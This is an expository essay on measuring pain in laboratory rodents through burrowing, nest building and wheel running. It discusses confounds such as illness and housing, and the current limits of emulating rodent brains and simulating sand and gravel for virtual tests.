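A drug can improve nest building in impaired animals and leave normal animals unchanged without relieving any pain. Researchers study fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability, in mice that lack the gene *Fmr1*. These mice build poor nests even when uninjured. In *Multiple Behavior Phenotypes of the Fragile-X Syndrome Mouse Model*, a drug called BPN14770 made their nests about as good as those of normal mice and had no effect on the normal mice's nests. This shows only that the drug corrected something wrong with the *Fmr1* mice, and doesn't suggest that they had been in pain.

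Illness is easier to mistake for pain when the drug that restores the behaviour is a painkiller. In Teeling and colleagues' experiments, the anti-inflammatory drug piroxicam restored burrowing two to four hours after LPS and did not affect healthy mice. Researchers look for this pattern as evidence of pain, but the main problem in these mice was probably illness.

The test can also fail because healthy animals have little room to improve. Shepherd and colleagues' healthy mice nearly emptied the red tube. A drug that made every mouse keener to dig could hardly have raised their scores, but it might have raised injured mice's scores much more, which would make it look like a painkiller.

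Stimulants can also give misleading results. Caffeine had failed to restore wheel running, but *N‐Demethylsinomenine Relieves Neuropathic Pain in Male Mice* reported that it restored nest building in mice with nerve injuries, as did the painkiller ketoprofen. Unless the caffeine relieved some pain, the nest test gave a false positive.

Opioids can lower or raise burrowing. They reduced it in healthy rats in the pooled data, but in *Affective state determination in a mouse model of colitis-associated colorectal cancer*, healthy mice given buprenorphine burrowed more on three of the test days. An increase in burrowing after buprenorphine could therefore reflect stimulation instead of pain relief.

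### Morphine in mice with colitis

Inflammatory bowel disease causes abdominal pain, but patients who take opioids tend to have more infections and a higher risk of death. This may be partly because sicker patients are more likely to need opioids. In *Morphine Exacerbates Experimental Colitis-Induced Depression of Nesting in Mice*, Cheatham, Muchhala and colleagues (2021) tested how morphine affected nest building in mice with colitis, an inflammation of the colon.

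The researchers induced colitis in male mice by putting an irritant called TNBS into the colon, and gave control mice the same liquid without TNBS. From the next day, they tested each mouse daily for a week, giving it morphine, ketoprofen or saline half an hour before running the six-zone gathering test for 100 minutes. Five to eight mice in each of these groups completed the week.

Colitis alone reduced nest building, most severely on the third day. By the seventh day the mice were gathering cotton about as well as the controls, though they still weighed less.

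In healthy mice, 1 and 3.2 mg/kg of morphine slowed nest building, but the effect wore off over the first few days of repeated injections. At 10 mg/kg, it lasted all week. The paper's abstract mentions only the effect of the highest dose.

In mice with colitis, 1 mg/kg of morphine made little difference to nest building, but 3.2 mg/kg made it worse. The difference was clear from the fourth day, and these mice had not recovered by the end of the week. The researchers left 10 mg/kg out of this comparison because mice with colitis lost weight rapidly at that dose and some died. They also excluded any mouse that died or lost more than 20% of its weight during the week, so the nesting results could understate the harm.

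The researchers measured movement in separate groups of six mice:

| Treatment | Distance moved in an open box |
|---|---|
| Morphine alone, 3.2 mg/kg a day | No significant change |
| Colitis alone | Reduced, most on day 3; recovered by day 7 |
| Colitis and morphine, 3.2 mg/kg a day | Normal on day 1; reduced from day 3 to day 7 |

Morphine may have relieved the pain of colitis on the first day, which would explain why the six mice with colitis that were given morphine moved normally. Two of them died on day 7. The healthy mice given morphine covered a normal distance but kept to the edges of the box, which can be a sign of anxiety.

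Overall, ketoprofen did not restore nest building at either 3.2 or 10 mg/kg, and the treated mice seemed slower to regain weight. Drugs of this type can damage the stomach and gut, which might have cancelled out any pain relief.

Ordinary sedation does not explain why morphine made nest building worse in mice with colitis. By the fifth day, healthy mice on 3.2 mg/kg were building normally, while mice with colitis on the same dose built worse nests than those given saline. Cheatham and colleagues suggest that morphine may have aggravated the inflammation, or that colitis may have made the mice develop tolerance to its pain relief faster. The first explanation would mean that the mice built less because they were more ill, and the second that they may still have been in pain. The researchers did not measure inflammation in this experiment, but morphine did not make the mice with colitis lose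 more weight, which is some evidence that it did not make them more ill.

A painkiller's failure to restore a behaviour is weak evidence that the animal is free of pain. Neither painkiller restored nest building in mice with colitis, so a researcher using the four-group test might wrongly conclude that these mice are not in pain. Colitis is painful in people, and in mice it makes the abdomen more sensitive to touch, an effect that morphine reduced in an earlier experiment.

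### How far can several measures narrow the cause?

Using several measures can rule out some causes, provided that the measures do not all decline for the same reasons. For example, *Burrowing into prion disease*, which introduced the burrowing test, studied mice injected with brain tissue infected with scrapie, a prion disease of sheep. From about week 12, the mice burrowed less but moved around more in an open box. General movement problems appeared only around week 18, so weakness could not explain the earlier drop in burrowing.

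*Early behavioural changes in scrapie affected mice* reports that mice with scrapie also drank less of a sweet glucose solution from about week 12. Drinking takes no digging, so the mice may have been losing interest in rewards generally. Their nests did not get worse until week 20. Someone who looked only at nests would have missed eight weeks of decline, and by week 20 weakness would have been a plausible explanation.

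Researchers can also separate causes by varying a single task. *The Effort‐Based Forage Task* (Grayson, Xeni and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a mouse goes through a tube to another box and pulls nesting material out through holes. Smaller holes make the work harder, and a larger foraging area is more unpleasant because mice dislike open spaces. A weak mouse should have most trouble with the small holes, and a frightened mouse with the large area. If a mouse collects little even when the holes are large and the area is small, it may lack motivation. Old mice and mice given a stress hormone for a long time collect less than usual. Pain complicates this reasoning because a sore paw could also make the small holes harder to use.

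Nest building and burrowing sometimes give different results. In *Refining pain management in mice by comparing multimodal analgesia and NSAID monotherapy*, operated mice generally built poorer nests during the first six hours after skull surgery, but they took significantly longer to start burrowing under only one of the painkiller treatments. Anaesthesia and painkillers without surgery affected neither measure, so the drugs alone probably did not cause the poor nests. It is less clear whether nest building was more sensitive to pain than burrowing or declined for another reason.

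*RELSA* describes a way to combine several measures, including burrowing, into one score for how badly a procedure affects an animal. The score is useful for deciding whether the animal needs help, but the separate results are better for finding the cause, because two animals could have the same score for different reasons.

Illness can reduce burrowing, nest building and running, so a decline in all three does little to distinguish illness from pain. Body temperature and blood tests for inflammation would help more, although an animal can be both ill and in pain.

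The case for pain is strongest when a general decline comes with signs at one place on the body. Suppose a rat digs less and keeps licking one paw, but has a normal temperature and grip. If it starts digging again when a local anaesthetic numbs that paw, it was very probably in pain. Internal or widespread pain is much harder to identify, because there may be no sore place to watch or numb. Loss of motivation is also hard to distinguish from lasting pain, because lasting pain can cause it. An animal that has lost interest in digging might not start again immediately, even if a painkiller works.

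## What do living rodents need before they dig, nest and run normally?

When a rodent doesn't dig, nest or run, that is a warning sign only if its surroundings allowed the behaviour and gave it a reason to do it. For example, a mouse in a warm room has less need for a thick nest.

### Ground to dig in

Early in the twentieth century, researchers at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia designed rat cages with loose material for burrowing and a running wheel 53 cm across. Other cages were designed mainly for low cost and easy cleaning, and today's standard cages give rats little chance to dig or climb. They are about 18–20 cm high, while a fully grown rat standing upright is 26–30 cm tall.

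Makowska and Weary (2016), in *The importance of burrowing, climbing and standing upright for laboratory rats*, recorded what rats do with more room. They raised 30 female rats in six tall wire cages, five to a cage. The bottom 30 cm of each cage held a mixture of earth, compost and peat, which the researchers watered every few days because tunnels in dry soil collapse. Burrowing here meant digging tunnels rather than emptying a tube. Infrared cameras filmed the cages day and night.

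| Age | Burrowing bouts per rat per day | Climbing bouts | Times standing upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About 30 | 76 | 178 |
| 13 months | About 30 | 7 | 73 |

The rats spent 20–30 minutes a day burrowing at every age tested, so an average bout lasted about a minute or a little less. They kept digging even when the soil already contained several tunnels, and the tunnel entrances changed almost daily. Rats busy on the upper floors would suddenly run down to the soil and start digging.

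Older rats rest more, so each minute of digging takes up a larger share of their active time. Makowska and Weary suggest that burrowing must matter to rats if they keep it up even as they rest more. Older rats also climb less, but climbing takes strength and balance, which rats lose with age, so the drop does not show that they care less about climbing.

The evidence that burrowing stays constant is not very precise. The researchers could not tell individual rats apart, so they used cage averages, four at three months and six later, and could easily have missed a moderate change. The drop in climbing is much too large to miss, and it matters for anyone choosing a baseline. A 13-month-old rat that climbs seven times a day is normal for its age, and an emulation of that rat would be too.

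Mice also dig when they have the chance. In *Using approach latency and anticipatory behaviour*, researchers let mice from ordinary cages into a furnished playpen, where the most common activities were digging, moving about, wheel running and climbing. The mice dug with both their front and back legs, which is difficult or impossible in a conventional cage. A thin layer of bedding may therefore allow some scratching but not normal digging.

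### Do rodents dig for the burrow or for the digging?

A burrow gives a wild rat shelter from predators, light and weather, and a place to sleep, store food and raise young. If a rodent digs only for shelter, a healthy one should dig less once it has a good burrow. This seems to be true of gerbils. Makowska and Weary cite evidence that laboratory gerbils, which are prone to repetitive digging, dig much less when they have an adequate artificial burrow.

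Mice, by contrast, may be motivated to dig even when they already have a burrow. In *Studies on the motivation for burrowing by laboratory mice*, Sherwin, Haug and Terkelsen (2004) let eight mice dig in one compartment of peat and then another, destroyed the burrows in one compartment, and gave the mice access to both. The mice spent as long digging as before, with no significant difference between the compartments, although they could have used the intact burrows without digging.

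Sherwin and colleagues concluded that mice need the act of digging itself. But the experiment used only eight mice, so it could have missed a modest difference between the compartments. The mice may also have wanted larger burrows than they had, even if those burrows were intact, since wild rats frequently extend and alter theirs.

In a second experiment, five mice had to work to reach the peat, and they kept working as the task got harder. This suggests strong motivation, but mice will also work just to go somewhere else. Sherwin (2007), in *The motivation of group-housed laboratory mice to leave an enriched laboratory cage*, gave mice companions, nesting material, a shelter and a running wheel. They still left this cage for an empty one at every level of difficulty tested. Sherwin and Nicol (1996), in *Reorganising behaviour in laboratory mice with varying cost of access to resources*,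 made mice cross shallow water to reach food, shelter, deep sawdust and other resources, and found them highly motivated to visit every area they could reach. The mice in the peat experiment may therefore have been working partly to explore.

It is still unclear whether rats dig only to get shelter. Makowska and Weary's rats had plastic pipes to hide in, but rats do not seem to find open-ended pipes satisfactory, so they may have dug because they still lacked a proper shelter. But some of them bounded in and out of the soil as they dug, which looks more like enjoyment than necessity. Makowska and Weary suggest that working towards safety may be rewarding in itself. If rats dig only for shelter, a rat with a comfortable ready-made burrow might dig little without being in pain.

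The shelter in a cage can also affect whether a test detects a problem. Gjendal, Ottesen and colleagues (2019), in *Burrowing and nest building activity in mice*, kept uninjured female mice on a grid floor for 24 hours. The mice then burrowed an average of 21 g less. The test was sensitive to this drop when they had only a cardboard tube for cover, without their usual shelter and nesting material. They also lost weight and showed less preference for sweetened water, so the grid floor had probably made them feel worse in general. Perhaps mice with a shelter divided their time between it and the burrow, which would make any change in burrowing harder to see.

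### Warmth and nesting material

Laboratories usually keep mice at 20–24 °C, which is comfortable for people. But below about 30 °C, known as the lower critical temperature, a mouse has to burn extra energy to stay warm. At normal laboratory temperatures, mice eat about 60% more than at 30 °C. Török and Bárdos (2026), in *Ethological Constraints and Welfare-Related Bias in Laboratory Mice*, warn that such cold can be a lasting strain on mice without making them look distressed.

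A nest warms only the place where the mouse sleeps, which avoids the problems of heating the whole room to 30 °C. Mice prefer that temperature when they are resting but show no preference when they are active, and warmer rooms make them more aggressive.

*Heat or Insulation* (Gaskill, Gordon and colleagues, 2012) measured how much nesting material a mouse would accept in place of warmth. The study tested 216 mice of three common strains, in groups of three. Each group had two cages joined by a tube, with water baths controlling their temperatures. One cage was always at 20 °C and contained between 0 and 10 g of crinkled paper strips. The other had no paper and was set to a temperature between 20 and 35 °C. The researchers changed the amount of paper every day for six days and recorded each mouse's location every ten minutes.

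| Temperature of the cage without paper | Mice spent more time there when the 20 °C cage held | Mice spent more time in the 20 °C cage when it held |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | No amount tested | 2–10 g |
| 23 °C | 0 g | 10 g |
| 26 °C | 0 g | No amount tested |
| 29 °C | 0–4 g | No amount tested |
| 32 °C | No amount tested | 8–10 g |
| 35 °C | No amount tested | 4–10 g |

Mice found the cool cage with 6 g of paper as attractive as the warmer cage at 29 °C, which is close to the temperature they prefer for sleeping. Resting mice also chose warmth over paper when they had less than 6 g. Gaskill and colleagues therefore recommend at least 6 g at normal laboratory temperatures, and perhaps as much as 10 g.

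These amounts were for three mice that could huddle together. A mouse living alone can't huddle, so we can't divide by three and conclude that 2 g is enough. Some nest tests give a single mouse only 2 or 3 g of cotton, which may be enough to show whether it can build a nest but may not keep it warm.

Many mice unexpectedly carried the paper through the tube to the warmer cage, one or two strips at a time. This was most common in C57BL/6 mice, a widely used black strain, least common in white BALB/c mice, and more common in females than males. The carrying makes the experiment harder to interpret, because a mouse that moved the paper no longer had to choose between warmth and a nest, though the analysis accounted for this. The carrying also suggests that mice want nests for more than warmth. A nest also hides them, and shelters can make laboratory animals less fearful.

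Temperature still affects how well mice build. When the nesting paper stayed in the cool cage, nests there were best if the other cage was just as cold, and got worse as the other cage got warmer. Gaskill and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which female C57BL/6 mice built dome-like nests even at 30 °C. A healthy mouse in a warm habitat might therefore build a poorer nest than usual, but would probably still build one.

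Mice also need material they can work with. Gaskill and colleagues chose long paper strips because the strips resemble what mice use in the wild, and because C57BL/6 mice build better nests with them than with other materials. *Energy Reallocation to Breeding Performance through Improved Nest Building in Laboratory Mice* (Gaskill, Pritchett-Corning and colleagues, 2013) later compared the strips with pressed cotton squares over six months. Ninety breeding pairs, kept at about 20 °C, received either 8 g of strips or 8 g of cotton each week, or only ordinary bedding.

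Both materials improved the nests, but C57BL/6 mice and a larger white strain called CD-1 built better ones with paper than with cotton. The researchers suspect that these strains have trouble pulling apart tightly pressed material, while BALB/c mice do not. A healthy mouse that wants a nest could therefore score low with a cotton square because it cannot shred the cotton.

Pairs with paper raised an average of 49 pups to weaning, compared with 47 for pairs with cotton and 37 for pairs with neither. The pairs with nesting material did not eat significantly more, so the energy that the nests saved probably went into the young. Mice in a cool cage can live and breed without a nest, but they raise fewer pups.

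In the same experiment, mice with nesting material built less enclosed nests when they had a litter, while mice with only bedding built better ones. Nursing makes a mother hot, and Gaskill and colleagues suggest that a well-insulated nest may have become too warm for her. Without nesting material, the pups still needed more protection from the cold. A nursing mother's nest score can therefore fall because her needs have changed, even if she is well.

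### Light and the time of day

Rats and mice are nocturnal. Makowska and Weary's rats burrowed, climbed and stood upright at all hours, but much more often in the dark. An internal clock in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, prepares the body for day and night, and light keeps this clock synchronised with the outside world. Light also affects nocturnal rodents' activity directly, with bright light suppressing it and dim light encouraging it. A lamp left on overnight could therefore stop a healthy mouse from running.

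Most laboratories switch the lights on and off abruptly or dim them without changing their colour, and give the animals little choice about how much light they see. Steel, Hankins and colleagues (2026) tested more natural conditions in *Simulated natural daylight and twilight modulate activity and light sampling behaviour*, using 12 C57BL/6 mice housed alone. They put a box in each cage with a dark nest chamber at the back and a slightly lighter chamber at the front, where the mouse could check the light outside as if from the mouth of a burrow. Motion sensors recorded where the mice were.

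When the lights were on for 12 hours a day, the mice spent an average of 0.8 hours in the light. One of the 12 mice did not use the box. A camera pointed at the open part of such a cage would record very little of a healthy mouse during the day.

Steel and colleagues then replaced the abrupt switch with a gradual change in brightness over two hours at dawn and dusk. The mice made more trips to the front chamber at both times, under both ordinary white lamps and lamps that imitated daylight. The daylight lamps also made the mice less active at night, although the nights were dark with both types of lamp.

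In the last stage, the researchers made the light bluer during twilight, as it is outdoors, while keeping the change in brightness the same. The mice became active half an hour earlier in the evening, and their trips to the front chamber peaked 1.1 hours earlier. The colour made no detectable difference at dawn.

All the mice went through the lighting conditions in the same order over about two months, so age or growing familiarity with the box could account for part of these differences. The experiment also could not show whether the twilight colours had shifted the internal clock or encouraged activity directly. Still, in a recording of only the first hour after dusk, a mouse could appear to run less just because it started half an hour later.

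Brightness also matters, and Török and Bárdos recommend 15–25 lux at cage level, roughly a tenth of the 200 lux that Steel and colleagues used for daytime. Many laboratory rats and mice are albino, so their eyes lack protective pigment and are especially vulnerable to bright light. Makowska and Weary note that common laboratory lighting can damage rats' retinas and even blind them.

Török and Bárdos also criticise the common practice of testing mice during the day, because results can differ from those at night. One alternative is to reverse the lighting so that the animals' night falls during working hours. Gjendal and colleagues found that mice burrowed equal amounts during working hours and just before dark. Both times were before dark, however, so the result does not show that mice burrow as much by day as at night.

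### What a poor cage does to an animal

A bare cage can prevent normal behaviour and also make rats stretch more often. At 13 months old, Makowska and Weary's rats stretched out sideways 53 times a day in standard cages, compared with about six times a day in tall cages. The researchers had expected more sideways stretching in standard cages, which are too low for rats to stretch upwards. But even with upward stretches included, the rats in tall cages stretched only about 13 to 21 times a day. Makowska and Weary suggest that the rats in standard cages were also stiff from moving so little.

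*Conventional laboratory housing increases morbidity and mortality in research rodents* (Cait, Cait and colleagues, 2022) pooled 214 studies of 6,495 rats and mice that compared conventional cages with cages containing extras such as wheels, nesting material or things to explore. Animals in conventional cages showed more signs of depression (a standardised mean difference of 1.24) and anxiety (0.91). When researchers induced cancer, stroke or heart disease, it was more severe in conventional cages (differences of 0.71 to 0.87). The death rate in conventional cages was about 1.5 times as high (95% interval 1.25 to 1.74).

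Cait and colleagues conclude that conventional housing is distressing enough to damage health. The signs of anxiety and depression support this, but the physical diseases are weaker evidence. Among the disease studies that the researchers sorted by what was added to the cage, about half added only a running wheel, and exercise could make animals healthier without making them less distressed. The researchers also could not tell which additions helped most.

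The label "enriched" has no fixed meaning either. *Bored at home?*, a review of the same field, notes that some cages described as enriched 25 years ago would now meet only basic recommendations. Adding a cardboard tube was sometimes enough for a cage to be called enriched.

In *Differences in Anticipatory Behaviour between Rats*, Makowska and Weary (2016) tried to measure more directly how housing affects rats' emotional state. They used the rats from their burrowing experiment, by then 19 months old. A sound signalled that a slice of banana would arrive in five minutes, and the researchers counted how often each rat changed what it was doing while it waited. Earlier work suggests that animals in poor conditions respond more strongly to the prospect of a treat, although severely depressed animals may stop responding.

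While waiting for a slice of banana, rats in standard cages performed about 15 actions a minute, compared with 10 for rats in tall cages. The rats in standard cages mostly reared up and moved around, while those in tall cages mostly sat facing the place where the banana would appear. Makowska and Weary take this as a sign of poorer welfare in standard cages. However, only eight rats from four standard cages took part, and the rats in tall cages had more companions and regularly received nuts, seeds and cereal, which alone may have made the banana less exciting to them. Neither an antidepressant nor a calming supplement changed the rats' behaviour, so it is unclear what emotional state the standard cages had produced.

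Living alone can also be harmful. Török and Bárdos describe it as a lasting source of stress that makes mice more anxious and changes how they respond to rewards. Many experiments on nest building, burrowing and wheel running tested animals that lived alone, so their baselines may already reflect some distress. Keeping male mice together is not always better, because they may fight, and the loser cannot get away in a cage.

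Gaskill and colleagues suggest that mice use nesting material better if they first encounter it when young. An old animal may be afraid of a new object or uninterested in it, so adding a wheel and some soil to a bare cage late in its life may not produce normal running and digging. Even in a suitable cage, mice need some practice with the burrowing tube before their scores become stable.

Rodents that lose an enriched cage can show effects not seen in rodents that never had one. In *Loss of Environmental Enrichment Elicits Behavioral and Physiological Dysregulation in Female Rats*, Morano, Hoskins and colleagues (2019) divided 80 female rats into four groups. Two groups spent each night in large cages with nine companions, ladders, huts and a changing supply of objects. After four weeks, one of these groups was moved to standard cages, where each rat lived alone. The other two groups never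 had the large cages. One spent its nights housed alone and the other in pairs.

Ten days after the loss, the rats that had been moved showed less preference for sugar water than either group that had never had a large cage. Four days later, they spent more time floating motionless in a tank of water, which many researchers interpret as giving up. Their stress hormones rose faster when the researchers confined them in a tube, but only in certain phases of the reproductive cycle.

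Being alone does not by itself explain these results, because the rats that had always spent their nights alone did better than the moved rats on both the sugar and swimming tests. But the moved rats had lost nine companions as well as the ladders and huts, and the experiment could not separate the effects of the two losses. The difference in sugar preference was also clear only on the first of three test days.

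Moving animals to a simpler cage can make them easier to film or measure, but it can also change how much they dig. A rat that has been digging in deep soil will stop if its new cage has none, and within a week or two the move may also distress it. Giving back the soil would then show whether the rat could still dig, but if it dug less than before, the move might be the reason.

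## Can present simulations supply sand, nesting fibre, warmth and daylight?

Software can already simulate a running wheel and a changing sky, and it could probably simulate a tube of gravel. Fine sand and shredded cotton are much harder because they consist of millions of moving pieces. The larger problem is that nobody has yet built a brain for the virtual rodent that would use them.

### How close is an emulated mouse?

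In November 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese partners announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. It has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Each neuron is a branching tree of compartments, and the program calculates the voltage and ion flow in each compartment. The simulated cortex was in a resting state and had no body.

Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds, according to a blog post by Liarokapis (2025), *Simulation of How Brain Works*. At that speed, an hour-long burrowing test would take about 32 hours, and a 12-hour night of nest building would take about 16 days.

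A cortex alone would not be enough for either test. Signals of harm reach it through the spinal cord, brainstem and thalamus, and the brainstem also generates the grooming sequence. The simulation's wiring and cell properties came from the institute's databases, so it does not copy any one mouse's cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of mouse brain with a dense map of its synapses is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, roughly 0.2% of the brain, containing about 120,000 neurons.

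Missing data are now a bigger obstacle than the number of neurons. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, which is the scale of a human brain and nearly a thousand times that of a mouse brain. The researchers derived the network from magnetic resonance scans, which cannot show individual synapses. To save memory, their program can also regenerate connections by a fixed procedure as needed instead of storing them. A machine that can run this network could run a mouse-sized one, but nobody has the measurements to make it match a particular mouse.

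The newest mouse project is still a proposal. Oota, Yokota and Mori (2026), in *Mus siliconus*, want to combine a mouse's skeleton, muscles, tendons and sense of touch with a simplified nervous system. They would build the body from X-ray scans and thin tissue sections, and represent neural activity with the Bonhoeffer–van der Pol model, usually written as two equations:

dv/dt = v − v³/3 − w + I

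dw/dt = ε(v + a − bw)

Here v is a neuron's voltage, w is its slower recovery after firing, I is its input, and a, b and ε are constants. The equations can produce a single pulse or a steady rhythm, so linked copies of them could drive walking. But they leave out most of what distinguishes one neuron from another. A model built from them might be useful for studying how mice move, but it would not reproduce the causes of behaviour in any individual mouse.

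### What moved Eon's virtual fly?

Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, says it wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years. The Verge's article *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) says "ambitious" is a generous description of that timeline. Eon is best known so far for a virtual fruit fly, which walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats in videos released in March 2026. Its chief executive said that Eon had uploaded a fly, and Human Progress published the claim that the emulated brain's own circuits drove the behaviour.

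Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It describes a model of about 140,000 simplified neurons, based on a map of the connections in an adult fly's brain. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends the model signals from the virtual body, calculates its response, and uses the activity of a few output neurons to direct the body.

One type of output neuron sets the fly's forward walking speed, and two others steer. A separate controller, trained to imitate the walking of real flies, moves the six legs. Grooming starts when virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The activity spreads through the brain model to neurons that trigger grooming in living flies, and a controller then performs the movements. The brain model therefore influences when the fly grooms, but not how it moves its legs.

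Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the brain model in Eon's simulated fly: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk. The simulation also lacks the roughly 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, that turn the brain's commands into coordinated steps in a living fly.

Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington made a related point in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a model of a nematode worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two, and the fly walked. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the company's own fly was not a full copy.

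The worm experiment shows that lifelike walking is poor evidence of a faithful brain, but the wiring in Eon's fly may still contribute to its behaviour. One reviewer noted that worm circuits also produce rhythms, which the trained network could have turned into steps. Another wanted the researchers to repeat the experiment with shuffled or random connections. The same control would suit Eon's fly. If the fly still groomed at the right moments after its connections were shuffled, its real wiring would have contributed little.

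A more serious limitation for studying pain is that Eon says its model largely lacks internal states, learning and hormonal changes. Illness, fear and loss of motivation all reduce digging in rodents. A model without such states could not reproduce this effect, even if it simulated leg movement well.

With better wiring maps, simulations may need fewer borrowed parts. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes a new map of a male fly's nervous system that includes the nerve cord, so simulated neurons could take over some of the walking controller's work. But he says that running a full loop from sensation to movement through an intact wiring map is still a research problem.

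### Virtual rats without a rat's brain

The bodies of virtual rats are more realistic than the networks that control them. *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019) describes a virtual rat based on measurements of laboratory rats. It has 38 controllable joint movements, touch sensors in its paws and a small camera on its head. The researchers trained an artificial neural network to control the body by rewarding success at four tasks: jumping gaps, collecting objects in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and tapping a ball twice, 0.8 seconds apart. The virtual rat learned all four tasks, but often moved unlike a real rat.

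Later researchers made the movement more natural by training controllers on recordings of living rats. *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used five-second clips of rats walking, rearing and grooming. Training rewarded the controller for matching the recorded posture and penalised it for using energy. On new clips, points on the virtual body were typically about 7 mm from where they should have been. When the controller followed three-hour recordings, about 83% of its attempts lasted at least two minutes before it strayed too far and the program reset it.

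A controller that can only copy recordings has no way to select the next action. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) addresses this by adding a network that produces varied, natural movements when the virtual rat has no immediate goal, which helps the rat explore and find rare rewards in foraging tasks.

If a controller was trained to imitate only healthy rats, nothing in its training would make it dig less when someone labels a virtual paw "inflamed". A stiff joint might make it limp, but the limp would be evidence only of the stiffness. Training it on recordings of injured rats would only teach it to copy them.

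A programmer could also make pain part of the reward. Suppose a virtual rat earns one point for each gram of gravel it moves and loses p points for each unit of force on a sore paw. If moving a gram takes two units of force, the rat gains:

points per gram = 1 − 2p

It should dig when p is below 0.5 and stop when p is above 0.5. Its digging would decline with "pain", but only because the programmer had chosen p. In an emulated brain, nobody would specify how much an inflamed paw should reduce digging, so the decline might be larger or smaller than anyone expected.

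Some models fall between imitation and emulation. In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a controller from what biologists know about the spinal circuits that make mammals walk. Their updated body, Rat v2, also has 38 actuated joint movements and measures contact forces at the fingers, palms, toes and heels. The controller learned to walk at different speeds and change gait without copying any recordings. Removing particular types of simulated neuron changed the gait in ways biologists have seen in animals lacking those cells.

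Rat v2's walking has some of the same internal causes as a real rat's. But the model has no circuits for pain, hunger or wanting to dig, and the researchers set its walking speed.

### From a wheel to a tube of gravel

All these rats move over solid surfaces. In a review of simulated animals, Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026), in *The embodied brain*, note that complex environments remain difficult to model and that most virtual bodies consist of rigid parts. Rigid parts are enough for a running wheel, which is a single object turning on a hinge:

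change in turning speed per second = (push from the paws − friction) / resistance of the wheel to being turned

The animal's push and the friction both act on the wheel as turning forces. The wheel's moment of inertia, or resistance to being turned, depends on its weight and how far that weight lies from the axle. The simulator calculates the distance run by multiplying the number of turns by the wheel's circumference. On a wheel 53 cm across, like those in the old Wistar cages, a kilometre is about 600 turns. The friction and weight need to be realistic, since a stiff or heavy wheel could discourage a healthy animal from running.

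Gravel is harder because every stone can move independently. The usual approach is the discrete element method, which treats each grain as a separate object. At each step, the program finds which grains are touching and lets them overlap very slightly. It then pushes them apart as if there were a spring between them:

force between two grains = stiffness × overlap + damping × speed of approach

Friction keeps the grains from sliding until the sideways force exceeds a set fraction of the force pressing them together. The program adds up the forces on each grain, moves it a tiny distance and repeats. The same forces act on the rat's paws, so it can sense the gravel's resistance.

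The burrowing test for rats uses 2.5 kg of material. If the grains are spheres of diameter d and density ρ, their number is:

number of grains = mass / (ρ × πd³ / 6)

The 2.5 kg of stone in the tube has a solid volume of about 962 cubic centimetres, at a density of 2.6 g per cubic centimetre. A sphere 5 mm across has a volume of 0.065 cubic centimetres, so the tube holds about 15,000 stones of that size. Sand grains 0.5 mm across have a thousandth of that volume, so the same mass of sand contains about 15 million grains.

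Sand also needs shorter time steps, because smaller grains have shorter collisions, roughly in proportion to their diameter. A collision lasts a fraction of a millisecond, and the program must calculate several steps during it or the grains may fly apart unrealistically. Programmers often make the grains softer than real stone to lengthen the collisions. For softened grains, steps of 10 microseconds for the gravel and 1 microsecond for the sand would be reasonable.

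The figures in the table are based on one graphics card updating 100 million grains per second, a round number for illustration. The real speed depends on the card, the software and the shape of the grains.

| | Gravel, 5 mm | Sand, 0.5 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Grains in 2.5 kg | 15,000 | 15 million |
| Steps per simulated second | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Grain updates per simulated second | 1.5 billion | 15 trillion |
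| Computing time for a one-hour test | 15 hours | 17 years |

Making the grains ten times smaller means simulating 1,000 times as many grains over ten times as many steps, which is 10,000 times the work. On these assumptions, gravel would run about 15 times slower than real time. A simulation of the mouse cortex ran 32 times slower than real time on one of the world's fastest supercomputers, so the gravel would take less time to simulate than the cortex. Sand would take far longer than either, even if the program skipped grains that are lying still.

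Real gravel is also angular, so its stones lock together, while simulated spheres roll off a pile too easily. A program can add artificial resistance to rolling or build each stone from several joined spheres, which is more realistic but multiplies the number of contacts.

The standard test for mice would be much easier to simulate, because it often uses food pellets. If a pellet weighs 3 g, a tube with 300 g holds only about 100 of them. But burrowing is less well established as a measure of pain in mice than in rats.

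Digging in any material would require the brain and body to exchange signals frequently. In Eon's fly they do so every 15 milliseconds, which the company says may be too slow for some behaviours. A paw moving at half a metre per second travels 7.5 mm in that time, so it could hit a 5 mm stone and pass it before the brain received any signal.

### Treating sand as one material

Engineers can avoid counting sand grains by treating sand as a continuous material that holds its shape until something pushes it too hard. In the material point method, the program divides the sand into small lumps that each carry a mass and a velocity. At every step it transfers these to a grid, calculates the forces there, and then moves the lumps. A common rule for when the material gives way is:

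greatest sideways stress = cohesion + pressure × tan φ

Cohesion is how strongly the material sticks together, and φ is its angle of friction, about 30° for many sands. The 2.5 kg of sand would take up about 1.6 litres, including the air between grains. With grid cells 5 mm wide and eight lumps in each, the program would track about 100,000 lumps instead of 15 million grains.

This approach doesn't work as well for gravel, because a 5 mm cell is only as wide as one stone. A rat moves thousands of grains at once when it pushes at sand, but only individual stones when it pushes at gravel. Researchers could therefore simulate sand as a continuous material and gravel stone by stone.

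Cohesion matters for tunnels. Makowska and Weary had to water their rats' soil because dry tunnels collapsed. For a simple vertical bank, engineers estimate the greatest height that will stand as:

height = 4 × cohesion × tan(45° + φ/2) / (density × gravity)

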